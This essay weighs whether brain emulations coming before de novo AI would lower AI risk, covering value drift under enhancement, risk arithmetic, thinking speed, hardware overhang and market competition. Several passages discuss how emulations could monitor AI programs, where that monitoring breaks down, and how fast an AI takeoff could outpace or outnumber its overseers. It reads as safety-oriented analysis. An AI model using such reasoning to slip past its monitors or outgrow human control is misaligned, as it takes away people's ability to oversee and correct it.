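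The extra 20 points would help more if the emulations used them to build a system that could supervise the next one. They might check an AI at 150 thoroughly enough to trust it, then use it to help check one at 180, and so on. Every check would have to be sound, since a flaw the emulations missed could affect every later system. An unenhanced emulation may also be no cleverer than the best humans. It can make more copies of itself, but if one copy can't follow an argument, many copies won't necessarily understand it any better.

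An AI may also be hard to understand because it reasons in an unfamiliar way. Emulations would find its reasoning as unfamiliar as we would, because an emulated brain is still a human brain.

### Making emulations smarter

These limits make enhancement tempting. Emulations could experiment on their own brains far more easily than we can on ours. They might adjust a few known settings, such as the strength of certain signals, and keep whatever helped. They could also imitate evolution by making many copies, altering each slightly, testing them all, keeping the best and repeating.

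Most of the altered copies would be worse than the original, because a brain depends on a vast number of parts that already fit together, and a random change is much more likely to disturb that fit than improve it. So the process would produce many psychologically damaged minds, each of which might be a suffering person. People horrified by that would refuse to take part. The emulations who went ahead would tend to be those who weren't much troubled by it, and they may not be the ones we would want in charge of human values.

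Values can drift because the tests measure only some of an emulation's traits. Suppose the test is a set of hard mathematical problems. One change improves memory and leaves everything else alone, while another improves concentration by making the emulation care less about other people. Both score well, so the test gives no reason to reject the second. After several rounds, the people judging the results have been altered too, so they may not see anything wrong with what they have become. If each round preserved 99% of what the original person cared about, fifty rounds would preserve about 60%. Real values can't be measured in percentages, but small losses can add up in this way without anyone making an obvious mistake.

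Eth replies that emulations would presumably avoid changes that would turn them into agents they didn't want to be. This is a safeguard when they can foresee what a change will do and are free to refuse it. But they often won't be able to foresee the effects of changing a brain that nobody fully understands, and an employer who wants faster work may not let them refuse.

One proposal aims to get some of the benefit of evolving smarter minds with less drift in their values. Emulations would run the evolutionary process only until it produced minds somewhat smarter than any human, with values still close to ours. Those minds would then work on safe de novo AI. Alternatively, the emulations could continue the process very slowly, with long gaps between rounds so that each improved generation had time to redesign it and reduce further drift. The minds might eventually become clever enough to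 improve themselves without changing their values, but those values might drift too far from ours before then.

Each round of the proposal would take a lot of subjective time, because nobody knows how to measure a mind's ability much faster than by giving it hard problems and waiting. Unaltered emulations running at the same speed could use that time to watch and intervene. But stopping early would work only if everyone with the technology stopped, because a group that continued for another ten rounds might overtake the rest. The plan therefore works best if one body owns emulation technology or regulates it tightly, and that body might abuse its position.

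If the plan failed, a superintelligence that began as a person could still keep some human values while losing others, leaving a future much worse than it could have been but better than extinction. It might also keep a human capacity for malice, so outcomes worse than extinction would become slightly more likely.

Embryo selection is a gentler route to smarter emulations. Parents could choose embryos with genes that favour intelligence, and some of the resulting adults could later volunteer for scanning. Their brains would have developed in the usual way, so there would be far fewer damaged minds, though the gains would be smaller. But these people could also work on AI safety without being emulated, so that part of the benefit would be available whether or not emulations came first.

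### A hundred years and the wrong answer

How much enhancement matters depends on how hard alignment is. One reader of the dialogue on davidad's plan thought faster alignment researchers wouldn't be enough, but upgraded ones might be. Another replied that ordinary researchers with a hundred years would probably succeed, if the problem can be solved at all. The first reader guessed that they would instead settle on a plausible-sounding solution that didn't work, use it and kill everyone.

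In most of science, a wrong theory eventually makes a prediction that fails. But a wrong theory of how to align superintelligence might pass every test on weaker systems and fail only on the superintelligence itself. Cryptography has had a milder version of this problem. The designers of some early public-key ciphers thought them secure, but other people broke them. Cryptographers could learn from those failures because they weren't catastrophic.

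Other readers asked whether the prediction applied to the best tenth of researchers, or to a community selected for caution, perhaps even one made up of many copies of Yudkowsky. They also asked why the researchers would have to build AI at the end of the hundred years, since they could keep waiting if they recognised that they hadn't solved the problem. So the sceptic has to claim both that ordinary researchers can't find the answer and that they can't tell they haven't found it. The second claim is more frightening, but careful selection might also help more with that problem than with the first, because intellectual honesty varies a great deal among equally clever people.

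### Three bands of difficulty

Even if emulations are better researchers, they change the outcome only if aligning superintelligence is too hard for biological humans but not for emulations. Suppose there is a 40% chance that biological humans could solve the problem, a 30% chance that only emulations could, and a 30% chance that neither could. If whoever can solve the problem does, and failure means catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 60% with humans doing the work and 30% with emulations doing it.

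If the emulation transition itself has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the total risk on the emulation-first path is 37%. That is much lower than 60%, but it assumes that emulations solve the problem whenever they are able to. The table shows the results under weaker versions of that assumption.

| What emulations achieve | Risk from AI | Total, with 10% risk from emulation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Succeed in the easy and middle bands | 30% | 37% |
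| Succeed in only half of the middle band | 45% | 50.5% |
| Fail in a quarter of the easy band | 40% | 46% |
| Both of these shortfalls | 55% | 59.5% |

An emulation might fail at an easy problem because copying had damaged its judgement, or because a reckless rival built AI first. In the last row, the emulations can still solve problems that we can't, but they have almost no advantage left.

The width of the middle band matters too. Let e be the chance that the problem is easy enough for humans, m the chance that only emulations can solve it, and E the risk of the emulation transition. Humans succeed with probability e. On the emulation-first path the chance of success is (1 − E)(e + m), so emulation-first is safer if

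m > e × E / (1 − E)

If E is 10%, the middle band (m) must be more than a ninth as wide as the easy band (e). If e is 40%, m must be above 4.4%. If e is 85%, m must be above 9.4%, which is most of the remaining 15%. If humans have only a 10% chance of making AI safe, m must be just over 1%.

We don't know how wide the middle band is likely to be. There may be many levels of ability above ours, and evolution didn't shape us to align superintelligent machines. If the difficulty could fall anywhere on a long scale, it would be a coincidence for it to fall between the abilities of the best humans and those of emulations who are only slightly better. That suggests the band is narrow. But researchers build on each other's results, so slightly better researchers who make fewer mistakes may in time get much further than their individual advantage would suggest.

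Enhancement would let emulations solve harder problems, but it could also make them less safe. Suppose it let them solve some problems that had been too hard for anyone, raising their chance of success from 70% to 80%. If it also risked corrupting their values badly enough to cause a catastrophe, it would be worth doing only if that risk were below 12.5%. The emulations would have to choose without knowing how hard the problem was. If they could already solve it, enhancing themselves would add danger for no benefit.

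## How much would faster thinking help?

Emulations that were no wiser than today's researchers might still make AI safer if they had far more time to work on it. Salamon and Shulman illustrate this with the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. Suppose a country led the race to build AI by four years and got emulations first. If it had enough hardware to run them at a thousand times human speed, they would experience four thousand years before the nearest rival caught up, and could spend that time designing safety measures. At a hundred times human speed, they would have four hundred years.

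No single researcher would last four thousand years. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says that an emulation has a useful career of perhaps a subjective century and must then retire to a slower speed. The project would therefore span about forty careers. Restarting researchers from saved states would lose what they had learned, so each generation would have to pass its knowledge to the next, for more than four times as long as any university has lasted.

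### What the four thousand years assume

The example works only if the rival has no emulations. Suppose the leader could build superintelligence today and the rival is four years of research behind. If the rival also gets emulations that run a thousand times faster than humans, it can do that research in about a day and a half. The leader's emulations experience that day and a half as four years, the same lead as when both sides were biological, but the rest of the world has a day and a half to react.

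The benefit of faster thinking depends on how long the leader has the technology to itself. At a thousandfold speed-up, each month of monopoly gives the leader about 83 subjective years. If a rival steals the technology after a week, the leader gets about 19 subjective years before the theft and another four while the rival catches up. *Superintelligence 27* includes Bostrom's more hopeful view that emulation would extend the frontrunner's lead and might let it develop AI with little disturbance from others. But a rival could steal an emulation more easily than a factory, because an emulation is a file.

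The leader also has to choose to wait. It can already build superintelligence, so the four thousand years are useful only if nobody in the project builds it early, whether from ambition or because they wrongly believe they have made it safe. Suppose the chance of such a lapse is one in a thousand per subjective decade. Over four hundred decades, the chance of at least one lapse is about 33%. The risk grows the longer the project spends thinking, although biological overseers who experience only four years might help to prevent a lapse.

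### The same speed for both sides

The main objection to Salamon and Shulman's argument is that speed helps the people building AI as much as it helps the people making it safe. Suppose building superintelligence takes ten years of research and making it safe takes fifteen. Biological researchers who start both jobs today will have the AI five years before they know how to control it. If emulations do both jobs a thousand times faster, they will finish the AI in about three and a half days and the safety work in about five and a half, so the AI will still come first.

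Hanson makes a similar point about the whole economy in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post answering critics who thought fast emulations would produce AI within hours. If innovation speeds up equally in every field, AI arrives sooner, but no field gains on any other. He also doubts that thinking a thousand times faster would bring close to a thousand times more progress. In some measured cases, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. If the same were true of speed, a thousandfold speed-up would produce about 32 times as much progress. One reader later commented that the post "has aged badly", which is a fair criticism of Hanson's forecast that AI built by the usual methods was centuries away, but his point about diminishing returns doesn't depend on that forecast. However, diminishing returns would slow both kinds of research, so they give no reason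 to expect safety to finish first.

Faster thinking can change the order if only careful people have it, as in Salamon's example, or if everyone has it but safety research benefits more. The second case depends on how much of each kind of research consists of thinking.

### The part that cannot be hurried

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a job. Let w be the share of the original time spent waiting, and let k be the speed-up factor for everything else. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

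1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Suppose that 60% of the time in capability research (work on making AI more powerful) is spent waiting for computer runs, compared with 20% in safety research. Thinking a hundred times faster would then make capability research only about 1.7 times faster, but safety research about 4.8 times faster. In the earlier example, the AI would take six years instead of ten, and the safety work just over three instead of fifteen, so the safety work would finish first even though both teams think equally fast.

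If the shares were reversed, the AI would take about two years and the safety work nine. At very high speeds the thinking takes almost no time, so the job with fewer years of unavoidable waiting finishes first. Emulations could pause themselves during a long run to avoid boredom and save money, but the run would still end on the same date.

The case for speed therefore depends on how much computing safety research needs. When Salamon gave her talk, much of the work on aligning superintelligence was mathematics and philosophy, which need little. A thousand subjective years could help greatly with a problem that people can solve on paper. Much alignment research today is experimental. Researchers might train a model with a hidden flaw to see whether an auditing method finds it, or examine a network's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. To an emulation running at a thousand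 times human speed, an eight-hour run would seem to take eleven months, and a three-month run 250 years.

Safety experiments may need less computing than capability research, because many use small or existing models, while capability researchers eventually have to train a large new one. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. If safety researchers can trust a result only after testing it on the most advanced system, they have to wait for the capability team to train that system. The figures of 20% and 60% are only illustrative, and the real gap could be much smaller.

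The 60% might also be far too high. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* examines two obstacles to rapid progress when AI systems do all the research. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. The paper argues that both would probably slow progress, but that such systems could still create dramatically more advanced ones within months without any extra computing power.

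Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, estimate the effect by imagining three AI companies with the same total computing power. The normal company has a year to work. The slow one has a week, a fifth as many staff and no researchers above the present median. The automated one has the equivalent of fifty years and fifty times as many staff, all of them world-class. They think the normal company would match the slow one's progress in at most a tenth of its year. If being slower reduces progress that much, they argue, being faster should increase it by a similarly large factor. Their best guess is that the automated company would make progress about twenty times faster than the normal one.

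Under Amdahl's law, a twentyfold gain is possible only if waiting takes up no more than 5% of the time. If that is true of capability research while waiting still takes up 20% of the time in safety research, faster thinking speeds up capability research more. But the reasons to expect a large gain apply to safety research too. Researchers with plenty of time to think can design better experiments and find ways to learn the same thing from smaller ones, so the share of time spent waiting isn't fixed in either field.

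Slowing researchers down may also do more harm than speeding them up does good. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farmer, who would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because the computing available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless. A reader of *Slow corporations* replied that the bottleneck is the number of experiments researchers can run near the largest scale of the day, which hasn't grown in the same way. If that reader is right, thinking speed matters less than Greenblatt and Lifland suppose. Their twentyfold figure is an intuition about imaginary companies, and it also includes the effect of a larger and better workforce.

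### Subjectively slower computers

Salamon and Shulman also think speed would help emulations monitor the AI programs they were experimenting with. Suppose a program takes an hour to do something dangerous while an emulation running at human speed watches it. On hardware ten times faster, the program would take six minutes. A biological supervisor would have only those six minutes to notice, but the emulation would also run ten times faster, so it would still experience an hour.

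The talk refers to Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Moore's law is the long trend towards cheaper and more powerful computer chips. Salamon suggests that the joke law would stop holding for emulations because they would speed up along with the computers. Their speed would let them keep up with a given program, but cheaper chips would still let more people afford to run dangerous experiments, however fast everyone thought.

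The argument also includes a comparison of emulations with the same program running on better hardware. A new AI that needs a hundredth of the computing for the same task might finish in 36 seconds of the emulation's subjective time instead of an hour. The emulation gains nothing from this invention because it still has to reproduce a brain. Someone could also give the AI more computers.

Emulations might not keep getting faster as hardware improves. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects computing to become steadily cheaper, but thinks typical emulation speeds may slowly fall because signals will take longer to cross larger cities of emulations. An AI that made better use of the new hardware would then think faster than the emulations supervising it, even without a cleverer design.

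Running many copies could make up for some of this. Salamon mentions multiple copies as well as high speed in her abstract, and a hundred copies could each read a hundredth of an AI's records. This would work well for finding a forbidden command in a long log, but less well when seeing what was wrong meant following the whole plan, because no copy would have read all of it.

### How fast could an emulation run?

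The thousandfold speed-up is doubtful for the first emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, estimates that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed with the connections that now link chips in data centres. The limit arises because a detailed brain model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can begin the next.

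At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). At five times human speed, it can take only 20. By the memo's estimate, if the model is spread over about 20,000 chips, each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its neurons, which leaves 9 for exchanging signals and updating connections. At ten times human speed, the whole step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates alone require. Adding chips would cost more but leave each one less to calculate. Even so, at a hundred times human speed a step would last only one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel across the network and back.

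According to the memo, the ideas are the author's own, but Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware estimates. The calculation also assumes a certain kind of neuron model, and a simpler one might run faster. A signal takes several milliseconds to cross a real brain, so distant parts of the model might be able to exchange signals less often. Five is best read as a rough estimate for machines like today's.

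Existing simulations are much slower still. The memo's example, from 2024, has 86 billion simplified neurons and runs at roughly 1/120 of real time. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, report that the simulation used 14,012 graphics chips and took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, depending on how often the neurons fired, so the memo's figure is the slowest case. The model had at most about 1,000 connections per neuron, while a human neuron may have as many as 10,000, and it left out the changes in those connections that allow a brain to learn. Even with these simplifications, it would have to run several hundred times faster to reach five times human speed.

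Faster processors alone wouldn't be enough. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a similar simulation, attributes the bottleneck to memory size and the time spent fetching data from memory and sending signals between machines. It also notes that no existing technology could run a realistic model of nearly a whole human brain faster than real time.

Hanson gets his much higher figures from what electronics could do in principle. In *Scales*, another chapter of *The Age of Em*, he observes that signals on circuit boards travel at least a million times faster than signals along nerve fibres. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch about ten billion times faster. If a program took 10,000 switching times to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation could run a million times faster than a brain, as long as energy and cooling were cheap.

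When Hanson compares signal speeds, he assumes an emulation about the size of a human brain, whereas the one in the memo would fill much of a data centre. At a thousand times human speed, the computer has a tenth of a microsecond to simulate each step of a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and a signal at half the speed of light travels only 15 metres in that time. Compact hardware designed for emulation might avoid this limit. Hanson expects the first emulations to run near human speed, and most to move early on to a common speed between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. The two estimates needn't conflict, because the memo is about the first emulations on ordinary machines and Hanson's typical speed is for a later, richer economy. A country with a four-year lead would have to start with whatever speed was available at the time.

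### Four years at five times human speed

At five times human speed, the leader would get twenty years of research instead of Salamon's four thousand. If the rival had equally fast emulations, it could catch up on four years of research in less than ten months. The table shows how many years of ordinary human progress in safety research the leader could make in its four calendar years if the rival had no emulations and the leader held off from building AI.

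| Share of safety research spent waiting | 5 times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 5% | 17 years | 67 years | 79 years |
| 20% | 11 years | 19 years | 20 years |
| 60% | 6 years | 7 years | 7 years |

If a fifth of the work in safety research is waiting, going from five times human speed to a thousand doesn't double the rate of progress. Very high speeds are worth having only if the research is almost entirely thinking.

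The benefit also depends on how much the extra research lowers the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that biological humans would face a 30% risk from AI after four years of safety research, and that each doubling of the research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. If the emulation transition carries a 10% risk, the break-even AI risk is again 22.2%, and reaching it would take about seven times as much research. Even with no waiting, a fivefold speed-up would lower the risk only to 23.5%. A thousandfold speed-up would be enough only if waiting took up less than about 14% of the work.

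Emulations could still make up the difference by doing better work or working in larger numbers. If the emulation transition had only a 2% chance of catastrophe, they would need less than one and a half times as much research. A fivefold speed-up would then be enough even if they spent 60% of their time waiting.

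## Would AI take off faster in a world already full of computers?

While emulations prepared for AI, their economy would be building the computers that AI could run on. Employers would keep buying hardware for emulations as long as one more emulation earned more than it cost to run. If someone then designed an AI that did the same work on a hundredth of the hardware, and it ran on all the computers that had been running emulations, there could be a hundred times as many AI workers as there had been emulations before anyone built another factory. Hardware that is already in place when a more efficient kind of AI arrives, so that the AI can use it at once, is called a compute overhang.

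Bostrom expects a larger hardware overhang to make takeoff faster. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he worries that people would have less chance to respond and that it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Plentiful hardware also lets developers use brute force where they lack understanding, and gives small projects, which he expects to be less careful, a better chance of succeeding. The one advantage he sees is that a faster takeoff makes a singleton more likely.

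A hardware overhang could also exist without emulations, though a reader of *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, from an earlier week of the same reading group, objected that it had probably been used up already and was a one-off event anyway. In 2026 the objection seems fair for the AI-first path, where AI already runs on very large stocks of chips and a better design mostly replaces a slightly worse one. Emulations would create a new overhang because they would fill a much larger stock of chips and use it far less efficiently. Bostrom thinks this inefficiency might slow the first transition, but it would also leave more hardware for AI to expand into later.

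### A million emulations' worth of chips

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Most of them would be needed for their memory. A brain has about 170 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), and the computer has to store the state of each one whether or not it is active. In the central case this takes about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the central estimate is roughly 20,000 chips. The arithmetic alone would need only about 5,000.

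An H100 also has circuits built to multiply large tables of numbers, and these do most of the arithmetic when the chip runs a language model. A brain simulation can't use these circuits, so an emulation would leave the most productive part of each chip idle. An AI that later ran on the same chips could use it.

The memo assumes that each running copy of a leading language model needs 8 to 16 chips. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could then run 1,250 to 2,500 copies, and the hardware for a million emulations could run 1.25 to 2.5 billion.

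Nobody could build that much hardware at present prices. A million emulations would need 20 billion chips, while the memo uses a forecast of only 40 million H100 equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. At $2 an hour per chip, they would cost about $350 trillion a year to run, roughly three times what the world economy produces. So the example is only a guide to the ratio between emulations and AI instances.

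Even the ratio is hard to interpret, because an instance is not equivalent to a human worker. It might take many instances, checking and correcting one another, to do the job of one emulation. If it took a hundred, the same chips would provide the equivalent of 12.5 to 25 million workers instead of billions. For other jobs, counting instances understates the gap. By the memo's estimate, a leading model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, or about a million times as much.

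Another way to estimate the gap is to consider how much computing a mind would need if it didn't have to copy the details of a brain. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020, which the memo cites, was that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. The memo's central figure for an emulation, after several reductions, is about 6 × 10¹⁷, or 600 times as much. A single H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second of the kind language models use. If AI designers needed only Carlsmith's figure and memory were no obstacle, the chips used for one emulation could run 20,000 minds. But the designers would also need to know what program to run, which Carlsmith's estimate doesn't address.

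### Cheaper emulations, smaller overhang

Emulations that cost $40,000 an hour could not take over an economy. The memo puts the cost of a senior office worker at about $200 an hour, so an emulation running at human speed would have to become about 200 times cheaper to compete. The size of the overhang depends on how the cost fell.

If chips became 200 times cheaper, an emulation would still occupy 20,000 of them, and those chips could run just as many AI instances as before. If engineers instead compressed each emulation to fit on 100 chips, those chips could run only 6 to 12 instances of a present-day model. The memo also considers the possibility that leading models in 2028 to 2030 will need more than 100 chips per instance. If an AI and an emulation each needed 100 chips, the same hardware could run equal numbers of them. The table shows how many AI instances could run on the hardware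 of one emulation.

| Chips per emulation | 8 chips per instance | 16 chips per instance | 100 chips per instance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 20,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 625 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 63 | 10 |
| 100 | 13 | 6 | 1 |

Nobody knows how far emulations could be compressed. Many synapses are very weak, and the memo suggests that leaving out the weakest 50% to 90% might cut memory use by a factor of two to ten, though nobody has validated this for a detailed brain simulation. Another method is distillation, which trains a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. According to a guess in the memo, this could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour with fairly little computation. Capturing how someone's beliefs change over years might require running the full emulation for years to produce the training data.

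Hanson was more optimistic in 2008, in an online debate with Yudkowsky later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He expected engineers to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily at first, by cutting corners and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding the brain's software well enough to write a new AI. If he was right, emulations would become cheap at about the time de novo AI became possible, leaving little time for an economy of cheap emulations to develop first.

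A mature emulation economy might also stop buying general-purpose chips. The memo's most efficient method updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which happens about once a second on average, so designers could save money with hardware that had a lot of slow memory and little else. A language model would run badly on such machines because it reads a large part of its stored numbers for every word it writes. An AI with sparse, brain-like activity would run better on them. Specialised hardware would therefore shrink the overhang for some kinds of AI and leave it nearly intact for others.

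### Less explosive for the overseers

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thinks the second transition should be less explosive because emulations would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI. This could be true even with a large overhang, because he is comparing AI with its overseers, while the overhang affects how quickly the total number of AI workers grows.

Suppose the number of AI workers rises from a handful to a hundred million over six calendar months. Biological overseers would have half a year to react, while emulations running at a hundred times human speed would experience fifty years, long enough for a career studying the problem. If the AI workers thought only twice as fast as the emulations, they wouldn't seem especially quick to them either. But if there were a million emulations, the AI workers would still outnumber them a hundred to one by the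 end.

The comparison is less favourable to emulations at lower speeds. If early emulations ran at most five times faster than people, as has been suggested, six months would feel like no more than two and a half years to them. A language model can already write in about a minute what takes a person several hours, so early emulations might be slower than the AI they were watching.

They might not stay numerous, because they run on the chips that the AI would take. If an AI worker needs g times less hardware than an emulation and AI takes a share f of the chips, the number of AI workers for each remaining emulation is

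f × g / (1 − f)

The table counts AI workers by the work they do, so that one AI worker equals one emulation.

| Times less hardware per AI worker | Share of chips needed to match emulations in number | AI workers per emulation with 10% of the chips | With half the chips |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 33% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 11 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 111 | 1,000 |

If an AI needed only a hundredth of the hardware that an emulation needs, AIs could equal emulations in number while 99% of the chips were still running emulations. An overseer who watched only for a drop in the number of emulations might notice very little.

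The overhang also affects how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose AI starts with 20,000 chips and could use 20 billion. If it had to wait for new chips, and the number available to it doubled every year, it would need about twenty years. If it could take over existing chips, it might need six weeks. Emulations running at a hundred times human speed would experience two thousand years in the first case and less than twelve in the second. Their speed gives them the most time when slow physical processes limit AI's growth, and the overhang removes one of the main potential limits, the wait for new chips.

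*Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a June 2011 post on the Extropians' mailing list, argues that emulations "force a softer takeoff" because they would gain brainpower mainly by running more copies or running faster, while improving the minds themselves would be slow compared with the pace of their society. That is plausible for the first transition, because every extra copy needs more hardware. The argument doesn't carry over to a de novo AI that inherits the emulations' hardware.

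### Hanson and Shulman on sudden growth

Two posts from the 2008 debate, both dated 22 November, discuss what happens when a new kind of worker arrives in a world that already has many computers. They are about the first transition, but much of the reasoning also applies to the second.

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson imagines many groups racing to produce the first cheap emulation. He doubts that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The first big cost savings would come easily, but most later ones would be small, and rivals would learn about them through leaks. Emulations would soon dominate the economy and speed up its growth. Hanson expects growth to then settle at a new, faster rate, as he thinks it did after farming and industry arrived. He accepts that growth could be sudden, but doubts that one project could use it to take over the world.

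In his reply, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman argues that once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the supply of experts no longer limits research on better emulations, and only the supply of hardware does. A government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies. A private firm could earn the money for hardware by selling music, books and games made by emulations, or approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled large data centres.

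He expresses the effect of hardware in a short equation. Let s be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As knowledge accumulates, e rises. The rate at which knowledge grows is then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman concludes that steady doubling would require e to depend on s in a very particular way, and that ten times more hardware would produce "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". The equation supports a slightly weaker conclusion. If hardware (h) stays constant over time, having ten times as much of it makes the same progress happen ten times faster. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at a steady rate, and the extra hardware only shortens each doubling, for example from a year to about five weeks. An explosion, in which each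 doubling is quicker than the last, requires e to rise faster than in proportion to s. It would then happen with any amount of hardware, but sooner with more.

The equation also assumes that twice as many researchers learn twice as much. Under the square-root rule from *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a thousandfold increase in hardware would let emulations make ten years of improvements in almost four months, rather than under four days. That would still be sudden for biological humans, but it would leave a government some time to act.

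Hanson replied that a project that uses its own emulations for research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out, so its researchers aren't really cheaper than anyone else's, and that rivals with money could invest in research too. Shulman answered that while only one project knew how to make affordable emulations, each dollar it spent on research would achieve far more than a rival's dollar. Hanson's argument about costs is sound once several projects have the technology, so a lot depends on how long one project can keep the method secret.

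Shulman's argument is stronger for the second transition because the hardware would be the machines that run an entire population of emulations, rather than a few server farms built for other purposes. A software improvement that made AI twice as efficient would add as many AI workers as the available hardware was already running.

Hanson's point about leaks is less comforting in the second transition. If the design for an efficient AI leaked within months, no single owner would get far ahead, but every owner of chips could start using it at about the same time. Leaks would make a takeover by one project less likely, but they would also make the total number of AI workers grow faster. People who mainly fear a single ruler therefore have more reason to welcome leaks than people who fear that humans and emulations together will lose control to AI.

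### When software needs more chips

The equation treats research as pure thinking, with hardware needed only to run the researchers, but AI research also needs hardware for experiments. Hanson notes in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that AI progress seems to come partly from hardware progress, which he expected to slow down.

Forethought's paper and Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate both suggest that automated AI research could advance quickly without extra chips. If so, AI could take off fast in a world of biological humans, even without a large overhang. The overhang would then mainly increase the number of AI workers.

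A large existing stock of computers would matter more if the sceptics are right that progress depends on experiments near the largest scale of the day. On the AI-first path, companies already devote large stocks of chips to AI, so they can't suddenly run many times more experiments of that size. In an emulation economy, AI researchers might have only 1% of the chips, while emulations used the rest. If owners gave the researchers another 9% after a breakthrough, they could run ten times as many experiments at the same scale. So if scarce computing would slow a takeoff today, we should expect it to slow one less in a world of emulations.

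The chips that run emulations would also be well suited to training AI. They would have to exchange signals often, so they would have the fast connections that large training runs need. But beyond some point, adding chips to a training run no longer makes it finish sooner, so each new generation of AI might still take months to train, even if an overhang let researchers train a hundred models at once.

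If AI can take off rapidly on the chips it already has, that speed is a danger whether emulations or AI come first, and an estimate of AI-first risk should already include it. The hardware overhang therefore counts against emulation-first only for the extra danger it adds to the second transition. That extra danger is largest if software progress needs many chips, emulations use chips inefficiently, and the hardware suits AI as well as it suits emulations.

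### Who could reassign the chips

The owners of the hardware would decide how much of it AI got, at least while AI obeyed the law. In a note to "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson says emulations might be slaves, free minds in debt whose creditors could repossess them, or free minds who rented their hardware and faced eviction if they couldn't pay. In each case, someone else could reassign the chips they ran on. Emulations that owned their hardware outright could refuse to give it up, although some might sell it or run AI on any they could spare.

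The way chip ownership is divided also matters. If AI were a hundred times as efficient as emulations, a company that owned a tenth of the world's chips could switch them to AI and run eleven AI workers for every remaining emulation. If ten thousand firms owned equal shares, none could do that alone, though they might all switch once AI was profitable. A government would have fewer owners to watch in a concentrated industry, but each owner could do more harm on its own.

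Switching the computers from emulations to AI might take very little time. An owner could save the emulation, load the AI and start it, without deleting anyone. Storing an emulation's two petabytes would cost about $40,000 a month, the same as running it for one hour, at the cloud price that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses for brain-scan data. The low price of storage would make it easier to defend replacing the emulations, since the owner could promise to restart them all later.

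Contracts and laws could make the change much slower. Suppose a law required a month's notice before any chip that was running an emulation could run something else. It would slow down owners who obeyed it, but not people using stolen computing power. Emulations running at a hundred times human speed would experience the month's notice as more than eight years, and those at five times human speed would experience it as five months.

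## Would competition push emulations to build AI quickly?

Chip owners could switch from running emulations to running AI only after somebody had built an AI worth switching to. In the economy Hanson describes, many firms would have a strong reason to build one before their rivals did.

### Cheap workers and thin margins

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects competition between copies to push wages down almost to the cost of running an emulation. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said that an employer pays for the hardware, a share of the worker's training, and whatever premium it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the same kind of job. Training costs little per worker because a million copies of one lawyer can share a million-dollar education at a dollar each. Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within about four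 times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds.

Factories could make emulated workers as fast as they make machines, so the economy could double every few weeks instead of about every fifteen years. Hanson thinks firms would be larger than today's firms and have bigger market shares, but charge smaller markups. He told io9 that a small gain in efficiency would let a firm displace more of its competitors than it does now.

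Suppose a firm sells a service for $100 and spends $97 providing it, including $60 on emulated workers. If a rival has an AI that does the emulations' work for $30, the rival's costs are $67. It can charge $90 and make $23 on each sale, while the first firm would lose $7 at that price. Whichever firm gets such an AI first can take the market, and its competitors have to copy it or close.

Governments would face the same pressure. If most places are slow to accept emulations, Hanson expects the few that welcome them to soon dominate the world, and the same argument applies to AI. If two cities start with economies of equal size, and one doubles every month while the other uses AI to double twice a month, the second economy will be 64 times as large as the first after six months.

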